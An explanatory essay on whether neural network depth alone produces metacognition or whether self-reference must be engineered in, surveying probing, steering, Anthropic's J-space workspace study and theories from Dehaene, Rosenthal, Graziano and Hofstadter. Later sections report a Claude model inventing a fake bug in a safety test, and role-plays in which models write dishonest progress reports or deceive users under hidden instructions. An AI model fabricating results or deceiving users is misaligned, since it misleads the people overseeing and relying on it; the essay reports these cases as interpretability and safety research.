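# Does depth alone give neural networks metacognition, or must self-reference be built in?

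## What metacognition, depth and self-reference mean in a neural network

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own processing. A student monitors her reading when she notices that she hasn't understood a page, and controls it when she rereads the page in response. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1960s and later found signs of it in monkeys, dolphins and infants. More recently, researchers have looked for it in artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Training on examples sets the strength of each connection. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

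If a neural network can monitor itself, that ability might develop as ordinary networks gain more and larger layers, or it might require an engineer to build in a part or loop that refers back to the network. The dispute is hard to follow partly because "metacognition" is loosely defined. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition for language models. Many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its answer and revises it, which is looser than the older definition from psychology.

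### The loop of monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental processes into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level keeps a model of the object-level that tracks how that work is going. In monitoring, information from the object-level updates this model. In control, the meta-level makes the object-level start, continue or stop a process.

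The relation is asymmetric because the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring and control can also occur separately. A mechanism can receive information about a system without being able to act on it, or issue commands to the system without receiving any information back.

A contestant on a quiz show such as "Jeopardy!" goes through the whole loop of monitoring and control in a second or two. She has to signal quickly that she can answer, often before the answer has come to her. Nelson and Narens suggested that such decisions rest on a rapid preliminary judgment, a feeling of knowing, and experiments show that people can make this judgment fairly accurately in less time than recall takes. Making the judgment is monitoring, and passing because the feeling is weak is control. If she simply passed on every third question, she would show no monitoring. She would show monitoring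 without control if she felt lost but pressed the buzzer anyway.

Inaccurate monitoring still counts as monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they later recalled 49% of the items. Their assessments were badly off but still determined when they stopped studying. Likewise, showing that a neural network's monitoring is unreliable does not show that it has none.

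Language models can also pass on a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option, abstaining, which the model chose on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. The abstention rate is not very informative, because the prompt urged caution and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. The choice of questions is more informative, because the model's confidence in the first round predicted which ones it would decline in the second. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was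 as likely to abstain as to answer, and confidence was roughly ten times as strong a predictor as the difficulty of the question.

When IBM's Watson beat two human champions on "Jeopardy!" in 2011, it computed a confidence rating for its answers and used the rating to decide whether to buzz, as the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming recounts in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* IBM's engineers programmed that step. GPT-4o is a general predictor of text, and if it contains a comparable step, training produced it.

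### Four things that often run together

A network that reads a hostile film review may encode that the review is hostile. This is a first-order representation, meaning one about the task or the world. A second-order representation is about a first-order one, such as a representation that the network's reading of the review is unreliable. The two are easy to confuse because every answer a network gives depends on its internal states and so, in some sense, reports on them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) borrow a distinction from programming: an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal signal passes a threshold. This rule could reliably detect tampering without representing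 anything about the network's states as such.

Scholars of human and animal minds disagree on whether metacognition requires second-order representation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one camp counts uncertainty as metacognitive only when a creature represents it in a judgment about its own mind. The other camp also accepts feelings that guide behaviour without such a judgment. It cites 20-month-old children, who turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, long before they talk about their mental states. Defining metacognition as monitoring and control does not settle this dispute. Under that definition, though, passing on a question is stronger evidence of metacognition when there are also signs that a separate process did the assessing.

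Self-monitoring is the half of the loop that receives information, and it doesn't require language. Fleming describes an experiment in which a dolphin named Natua learned to press a lever for an easier trial when two tones were hard to tell apart. The longer he wavered, the more likely he was to press it.

Introspection is reporting an internal state on the basis of that state rather than cues an outside observer also has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while others have to judge from her face or words. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning information about a system's own states that nobody can get from its inputs and outputs alone. Language models can seem to have privileged access when they do not. In one study, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly named its own sampling temperature,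 the setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. A later test found that such reports follow the style of the sentence rather than the setting, so any attentive reader could have made the same guess.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's report about its own state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. The influence must run inside the model, not through text it has already written. The report must also come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. If researchers stimulate a model's "love" signal and ask what it is thinking about, the answer "I am thinking about love" is weak evidence, since the model may have begun the sentence as usual and the stimulation then made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey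 therefore asks models whether they notice anything unexpected, which requires a step beyond putting the state into words, though he grants that this gives only indirect evidence of a second-order representation. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids self-reports because language models have absorbed so much introspective prose that they can easily produce a convincing self-description. He instead lets models hand questions to a teammate and studies which ones they hand over.

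Self-reference is a structural property of systems that represent or act on themselves. A system can have it without monitoring anything. For example, a program can print its own source code without checking whether it is working well. An explicit self-reference structure is a part or connection that designers add so that a network represents, evaluates or modifies itself, much as Watson's confidence rating evaluated Watson's answers.

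Consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience, is distinct from metacognition. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) hold that functional capacities such as metacognition could exist without any experience, and that most animals plausibly have feelings although they do poorly on metacognition. Some theories of consciousness do give self-monitoring a central role. But whether depth is enough for metacognition is a question about function, about what a network can detect in its own processing and what it does as a result, and answering it would not settle whether the network has experiences.

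### Layers, the residual stream and the token loop

Nearly all the language models in this debate are transformers. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the stream's current state h, computes F(h) and adds the result back in, so the new state is h + F(h). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what an early layer writes stays available to every later one unless a later layer deletes it. One part of each layer, attention, also copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

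Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in sequence, so a deeper network has more steps in which one computation can use the result of another. Width is the number of units in each layer, and a wider network can process more information at each step. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and in large models the residual stream can hold tens of thousands of numbers for each token.

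A forward pass is one run of the signal from the first layer to the last, and in a standard transformer the signal never returns to an earlier layer. Layer 60 can use the output of layer 20, so a later layer could in principle assess an earlier one's result. A plain stack of layers therefore has room for something like an object-level and a meta-level. But layer 60 cannot send its assessment back to layer 20 in the same pass, so it can only influence what comes after it.

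A language model has a loop outside the forward pass. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so its output becomes part of its input. This lets the model write that a step looks wrong and then redo it. However, a conclusion reached in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token. Because this route runs through text that anyone can read, self-knowledge gained this way fails Lindsey's requirement that the influence stay internal.

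Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. Post-training normally changes the strengths of the connections but not the number of layers, so depth cannot explain a difference in how well a base model and its post-trained version monitor themselves.

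### Probes and steering vectors

Behaviour alone is rarely enough to tell whether a network monitors itself, so researchers also look at its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from those activations. The simplest probe is a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the higher their score.

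*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives an example close to the quiz player's feeling of knowing. The study trained a probe to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the programming task, before the model had written anything. Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the probe would rank the success higher about 88% of the time, compared with about 66% for a prediction based on prompt length.

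The information was there, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer reads. In that case, only the researcher is using the information to monitor the network.

Steering vectors can test whether a model uses information represented in its activations. Researchers typically average the activations over two contrasting sets of cases, subtract one average from the other and add the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. If behaviour shifts as predicted, something along that direction affects what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues built a confidence vector for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, from 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The model's abstention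 rate was 66.5% when they steered it toward low confidence and 7.0% when they steered it toward high confidence. They estimate that a shift in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for about a quarter.

This is much better evidence of control than a probe could give. But the vector may represent some inclination to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining.

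Researchers who find a signal in a network may still not know how to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detecting a concept with steering it in three models. For truthfulness and for sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered it. They also pushed the models toward answering "unknown" on factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it repeated consistently.

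### Four answers

Besides depth and explicit design, a network can also gain structure that nobody designed, through training. Elhage and colleagues studied one example, the induction head, which predicts that when a token reappears, it will be followed by the same token as before. It formed only in models with at least two attention layers, so depth made it possible but did not build it. Self-monitoring could arise in a similar way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces internal components, a "gate" and a "router", that influence whether a model reports tampering with its activations and where it locates the tampering. It also matters what counts as the system, because van Duijn and colleagues note that metacognition may arise in a whole agent, a model together with the software that checks its work, and not in the model alone. It is also possible that neural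 networks do not have metacognition yet.

Here are four views on whether depth alone can give a neural network metacognition. On the scale view, an ordinary network that is deep, wide or large enough comes to monitor itself without any special part. On the built-in view, self-reference must be designed in, because a plain stack of layers lacks something that metacognition requires. On the training view, what a network learned to do, especially in post-training, matters more than its architecture. On the sceptical view, no one has yet shown that current models have metacognition, so there is nothing yet for size, design or training to explain.

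Only the scale view and the built-in view directly contradict each other. Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best on most of his introspection tasks, but also that different post-training of the same base model could change the results substantially. These findings partly support both the scale view and the training view. Singh and colleagues, whose paper states the sceptical view most clearly, argue that the tests so far cannot distinguish a network that represents its own states from one that merely reacts when something is unusual. They do not argue that a transformer could never monitor itself.

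## The case that large ordinary networks develop self-monitoring unaided

The scale view starts from the fact that a layer near the top of a transformer can read what the layers below it computed, so it could respond to the quality of that computation as well as its content. A network that can detect when its own computation is going badly should predict text better than one that cannot, and training strengthens the connections that improve prediction. If this is right, a large enough network will come to monitor itself.

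### A monitor made from two scores

Suppose a network is choosing between two answers, and one of its layers scores them 2.0 and 0.5. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the first answer gets 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would leave the 82% unchanged.

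A unit in the next layer could subtract the second score from the first and output "sure" when the difference is above 1. Here the difference is 1.5, so the unit outputs "sure". If the scores had been 1.1 and 0.9, the first answer would still have received the higher probability, 55%, but the unit would not have output "sure". In that case, a later layer could shift the network's output toward "I don't know", which would add control to the monitoring.

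All of this fits into one forward pass and needs only ordinary units, so a network can monitor itself without a loop or a special part. But the example doesn't show that even a large network would learn these connections. It is also doubtful that the unit has a second-order representation, because a gap of 1.5 could just as well represent a fact about the question, namely that one answer fits it much better than the other. The tampering alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined has the same weakness.

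### Why training might produce one

Pretraining rewards a network for getting its confidence right. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives its favourite a probability of 82% in a kind of case where the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is about 0.80, whereas a probability of 60% would reduce it to about 0.67. Tracking how reliable its guesses are can therefore help the network lower its penalty. However, the network could also learn to give less extreme scores in such cases from the start, without any part of it assessing another part.

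Planning and multi-step reasoning provide another reason. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, explains it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited to one of its own studies. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single forward pass, a model has to store the intermediate result, 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Models also retrieve facts before it is clear which ones they will need. After the words "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves both basketball and Chicago, and many later computations might use either. It is efficient to write each concept in one consistent format that any later layer can read, much as many parts of a program can share one interface.

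*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed evidence so far for the scale view. Gurnee and colleagues expect a shared format to also help a model answer questions about its own processing. This is a further claim, because a store of intermediate results can contain "seven" without any information about how reliable that result is.

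### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. The researchers took no position on whether models have experiences. They looked for representations that a model could put into words if asked, then tested whether these had the other functions of a workspace.

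Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if a layer's activations changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output of a calculation changes per unit of change in each input. For every layer ℓ, the researchers computed an average one:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average runs over many such pairs of tokens in 1,000 stretches of text. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step:

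lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The function norm rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many texts filters out effects that an activation has only in one context and leaves what it generally makes the model more likely to say.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the website Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and so treats every layer as if it were the last. It detected "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers.

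Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space never explains more than about 10% of the variance in the model's activations. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, it emerged in training without anyone designing it and is already present in the base model.

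### Five functional tests

The researchers tested five properties, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, starting with verbal report. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equally strong rugby direction, the model named rugby. In a stricter version, they split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The inside part carried only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

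Instructions also change the contents of the J-space. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" ranked first in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" at later layers.

To test internal reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 questions. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had computed the number. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some "6".

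If the J-space is a shared store, one change to it should affect many computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over a wider range of concepts, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps between countries nearly always worked, while swaps between small numbers never did at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match the format it uses for them.

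The last property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing should not need the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell. Translation and summarising fell well below the level of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because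 the text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

The tests show that later layers use first-order representations such as "spider" and "France", but not that any part of the network assesses them, so they don't yet demonstrate self-monitoring. They do support the first part of the scale view's argument, that training can give an ordinary network a common store of results. They also suggest that a network can report little of its processing. In one experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width, but the character count appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked about it.

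### Where in the stack the workspace appears

Gurnee and colleagues numbered layers by their position in the stack, from 0 to 100. The J-space behaves like a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92. Below that range the lens gives mostly noise, and above it the lens gives just the words the model is about to produce.

These boundaries could have been an artifact of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test without it. They blended the input representations of two countries and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, the activations were close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two as the proportions changed.

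The evidence doesn't show that a workspace needs a certain depth before it can form. The first third of the stack may lack such content, or the lens may fail to read it there. Even if a workspace does begin 38% of the way up a large model, that position doesn't establish how many layers a network must have to develop one.

### Signs that the model monitors itself

To look for self-monitoring, the researchers compared what a post-trained model and its base model represented while reading a user's message. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the user had finished, while the base model's contained "pain" and "feels". The warnings assess the user's situation, so they are not metacognition, but post-training seems to have filled the J-space with the assistant's reactions.

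Three further experiments concerned the assistant's own conduct. In the first, the model played characters other than Claude, such as a cynic or a demon. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the start of its turn, but not when it spoke as itself, and never in the base model. A representation that the coming reply is out of character is about the model's own behaviour, though the model could have formed it from the role-play instruction in the text.

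Next, the researchers found out which of two debatable outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and started its answer with the other one. Right after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's J-space, much more than in the base model or after options the model did prefer. In 88% of cases the model still went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, so if the "BUT" is an assessment, this is monitoring without control. When the researchers instead started the answer with a factual error, or with a choice that obviously didn't fit another person's views, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Words of conflict such as "false" appeared in those cases in the base model too, but a model can notice that a sentence names the wrong capital city by knowing geography, without knowing anything about itself.

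One experiment examined a state that leaves no trace in the text. The researchers told the base and post-trained models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both copied it perfectly, but the forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

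Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they have not shown that the failure caused the words. An instruction not to think of something might bring failure to mind no matter how well the model complies, as it might for a person. Comparing trials where suppression succeeded with trials where it failed would help, but it hardly ever succeeded. The experiment also fits poorly with the scale view, because post-training normally leaves the number of layers unchanged. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, likewise see a workspace in the base model but no evident self-monitoring, although the base model's rates were not zero.

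In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model made this decision, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word about deception. This looks like a model representing what it is doing, but the evidence is a single transcript.

Outside Anthropic, Nanda and two of his students found signs that a model may notice when it hasn't understood something. They applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, crossword clues, lines of verse and gibberish. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and verse less often. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the nutritional value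 of eggs. If the tokens represent the model's own failure to understand, then it monitors itself in a way that affects its behaviour, though nobody built it to do so. But the tokens could instead represent the ambiguity of the sentence. The results are also preliminary. The researchers picked the prompts by hand, and removing the tokens, rather than steering against them, had little effect.

### Training a model to reflect

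If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about its conduct should change the conduct. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten thousand tasks, stopped the model partway through each and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to give those answers without seeing the principles, but did not train it on the actions themselves.

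Nobody asked the model to reflect during the evaluations, and it didn't do so in writing. In 27 cases, the model played an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and it had to write a progress report. After training, its average dishonesty score, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "honestly" and "reflection" had become more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the dishonesty score rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, removing 63 directions raised the deception score only partway, to 0.23.

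The removal experiment is good evidence that the new contents of the J-space changed the model's behavior, but weaker evidence of metacognition. "Honest" in the J-space may be an assessment of the model's own report or a general consideration that now comes up in this kind of task, as "danger" does when someone mentions an overdose. Nanda also thinks that many theories of how language models work could have suggested this training method, so its success does little to support the workspace account in particular. The improvement came from extra training on an unchanged architecture.

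### What the study leaves open

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. If both "spider" and "wrong" appear, the list doesn't show whether the model represents its own guess of "spider" as wrong. This is a serious limitation when looking for second-order representations. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the J-space contains representations of other representations or only first-order ones in a more accessible format. Words such as "thinking" and "focused" sometimes appear in it, but during the citrus and arithmetic tasks they appeared at earlier layers than the fruit or the number. A monitor that reads a finished result would appear in later layers than the result, so these words may instead reflect the instruction to concentrate.

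Outside readers accept some of the claims more readily than others. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single workspace, since many separate mechanisms might make them available. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind, although his replication on Qwen only partly succeeded. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the experimenters made mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so those results could not show that the model used the middle step.

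Gurnee and colleagues also did not set out to isolate the effect of depth, and they did not compare a shallow and a deep network trained on the same text. They mostly examined large, finished models, and they do not know how the workspace changes with model size or when it appears in pretraining. Their base model shows that an ordinary transformer can develop a shared store of results that nobody designed. That store could result from the model's depth, its width, the amount of text it learned from, or the text itself, much of which people wrote while explaining their own reasoning.

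## The case that self-reference has to be built in

The view that self-reference must be built in can explain why Claude's base model had a shared store of results but few signs of self-monitoring. Sharing information across a network is different from assessing how well the network is doing, and ordinary training might produce the first without the second. Designers would then have to add a part that represents the network's own processing, or a connection that carries its results back to an earlier stage. Most of the support for this view comes from theories of consciousness, which are relevant here for the structures they require, whether or not they are right about experience.

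### A car that knows its own limits

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it*, sort the brain's computations into three kinds. C0 is unconscious processing, such as recognising a face. C1 is the global availability of a piece of information for report, memory and planning at once. C2 is self-monitoring, which they equate with metacognition.

Their example is a car whose low-fuel light comes on. In an ordinary car, nothing else changes, and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its GPS map. If the car had C1, the fuel signal would reach the other modules, which could plan a stop. If it also had C2, it would keep a list of its subprograms, estimate how likely each was to succeed at a given task, and revise those estimates when a part failed.

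Global availability (C1) and self-monitoring (C2) can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they haven't consciously noticed it, which is self-monitoring without global availability. Conversely, a false memory can come to mind without any accurate sense of how unreliable it is. So even strong evidence that a network has a workspace, such as the J-space, would not be evidence that it monitors itself.

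In 2017, Dehaene and his co-authors placed feedforward networks, in which signals travel only one way, at C0. They wrote that most machine-learning systems did not represent the limits of their own knowledge. The exceptions they listed were systems with something added, such as programs that compute with probability distributions, robots programmed to track their own learning, and a second network trained to predict the first one's performance. These examples seem to support the view that self-reference must be built in, though C2 is defined by what a system does, so a network that learned to monitor itself would also qualify.

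It is also unclear how much a monitor has to do to count as C2. In a letter responding to the review, Olivia Carter and six colleagues objected that many AI systems already had metacognitive capacities, such as confidence estimates, and that these don't indicate subjective experience. If a confidence estimate is enough for C2, C2 was already common in 2018, and if it isn't, the definition needs to specify what else a system must have.

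### Thoughts about thoughts, and models of attention

The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is suitably aware of being in it. Seeing a red light is a first-order state, and on his theory it becomes a conscious experience when a higher-order state represents the seeing. The theory does not require anyone to have designed the higher-order state.

Rosenthal's theory is also a theory of consciousness rather than metacognition. Yoshizawa and Mogi (2026) report in *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models* that Rosenthal himself suggested the two have little in common, although both involve higher-order states. A defender of the built-in view can borrow his idea of a second-order representation, but can't cite him for the claim that engineers must supply it.

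Brain research gives some support to the idea of a dedicated monitor. Dehaene and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex impaired judgments about performance but not the performance itself, as one would expect if a separate circuit did the judging. But a machine might not need a separate monitor. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, note that the J-space shares its units with other content, whereas their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain. They suspect that brains evolved these neurons because of physical constraints that computers don't share. They are discussing the workspace, but the same could be true of a monitor.

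The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes a more specific structure called an attention schema. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) explains his theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it does of the body, and uses the model to predict and control where attention goes. A transformer's attention layers set how much weight each earlier token gets, but they do not amount to an attention schema. A schema would have to represent that weighting, for example that most of the weight is now on the third sentence, and help to keep it there or move it elsewhere.

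Attention schemas could arise by design or through training. Some researchers have given small artificial agents a direct signal of their own and other agents' attention. Normandale and colleagues also cite findings that the largest language models can monitor and adjust their attention without being given such a signal. They propose finding a variable inside a model that seems to represent its attention, then disturbing it. If what the model prioritises and what it reports both shifted as predicted, the variable would be functioning as a schema. The test would apply to both engineered and learned schemas.

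### Hofstadter's strange loop

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is most often associated with the idea that minds depend on self-reference. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he argued that a self, or "I", is a kind of feedback loop. Science News' *Self as Symbol* compares this loop to the screech of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

Hofstadter took the idea from a proof in logic. As he told Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried in the 1910s to base all of mathematics on a system of logic in which no sentence could refer to itself, because such sentences lead to paradoxes. Kurt Gödel got around the ban about twenty years later by turning formulas into numbers. For example, if the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 can become 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.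 Any statement about the number 90 can then also be read as a statement about that formula. Gödel constructed a formula, with some number g, that can be read in this way:

There is no proof of the formula whose number is g.

Since g is its own number, the formula states that it has no proof.

Hofstadter sees the brain similarly. At one level it consists of lifeless molecules, and at another it contains a model of itself. In his view, a strange loop therefore has to exist, but nobody has to design it. *Principia Mathematica*, his founding example, was even designed to keep such loops out. However, Gödel's formula doesn't monitor anything. Arithmetic contains a sentence about its own proofs, but that sentence doesn't change any calculation.

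The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that language models have refuted the idea that AI needs explicit self-reference. Nobody built any into the network, the chips or the training, yet models discuss themselves fluently. In his view, they gained this ability along with the ability to discuss everything else, just as a general-purpose computer can run a program on its own code without being specially designed to. He doesn't count the instructions that tell a model its role as built-in self-reference, and he regards the loop that feeds each output token back into the model as mere feedback. He also grants that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never said anyone had to engineer the loops.

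Aaronson's argument works well against the claim that conversational intelligence requires designed self-reference. It is less relevant to metacognition, because a model can talk about itself using what it has read, just as a doctor can explain how the liver works without being able to sense her own.

Hofstadter has conceded a good deal. He told Kim he was completely surprised that language models are feedforward, and would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He already accepted that the models' words could have meaning if those words systematically tracked things in the world. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness, though he did not know how far along this progression the systems were.

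Hofstadter's 2026 essay "Is there an 'I' in AI?" contains a similar chain of reasoning. In the passage that Dehaene and Naccache quote, he says that words refer to things once they behave like those things, that there is then thinking behind the words, and that where there is thinking there is also consciousness and a genuine "I". He mentions no loop in any of these steps, let alone one added by an engineer. He also warns against treating consciousness as an essence that a thing either has or lacks. Dehaene and Naccache find the essay insightful but call the quoted stance behaviourist, because it risks reading too much depth into mere words, and they would rather look inside the system.

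Hofstadter still connects loops with selves, but he doubts that fluent talk about recursion is evidence of either. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient*, Gary Marcus reprints Hofstadter's reply to a reader who believed a language model had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails, many of them treating recursion as a holy grail. He answered that recursion is relevant to consciousness and the "I", but not in the sense the emails gave it, and referred the reader to *I Am a Strange Loop*. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, including joy, suffering and the fear of death. He does not ask designers to build a loop into the network.

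### The argument in three premises

None of the four theories, then, requires a designer. The built-in view needs a further argument about what ordinary networks can learn, and it can be put in three premises:

1. Metacognition requires a representation of the system's own processing.
2. A network can have such a representation only if some part of it has that representation as a dedicated training target, or if a return path carries later results back to earlier stages.
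3. Training a plain stack of layers to predict text provides neither a dedicated target nor a return path.

It would follow that a plain stack trained on prediction cannot have metacognition, however deep it is.

A metacognitive judgment such as "I probably got that wrong" requires a representation of one's own processing, but it is less clear that simple error detection does. Just after a person presses the wrong button, and before any feedback, scalp electrodes pick up a characteristic signal. Dehaene and colleagues give two possible explanations. The brain may keep weighing the evidence after the response and infer an error if the new evidence points the other way. Or one circuit may guide the movement while another tracks the intention, and the brain signals an error when the two disagree. Either mechanism could catch a mistake by comparing two first-order results, without representing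 the processing that produced them.

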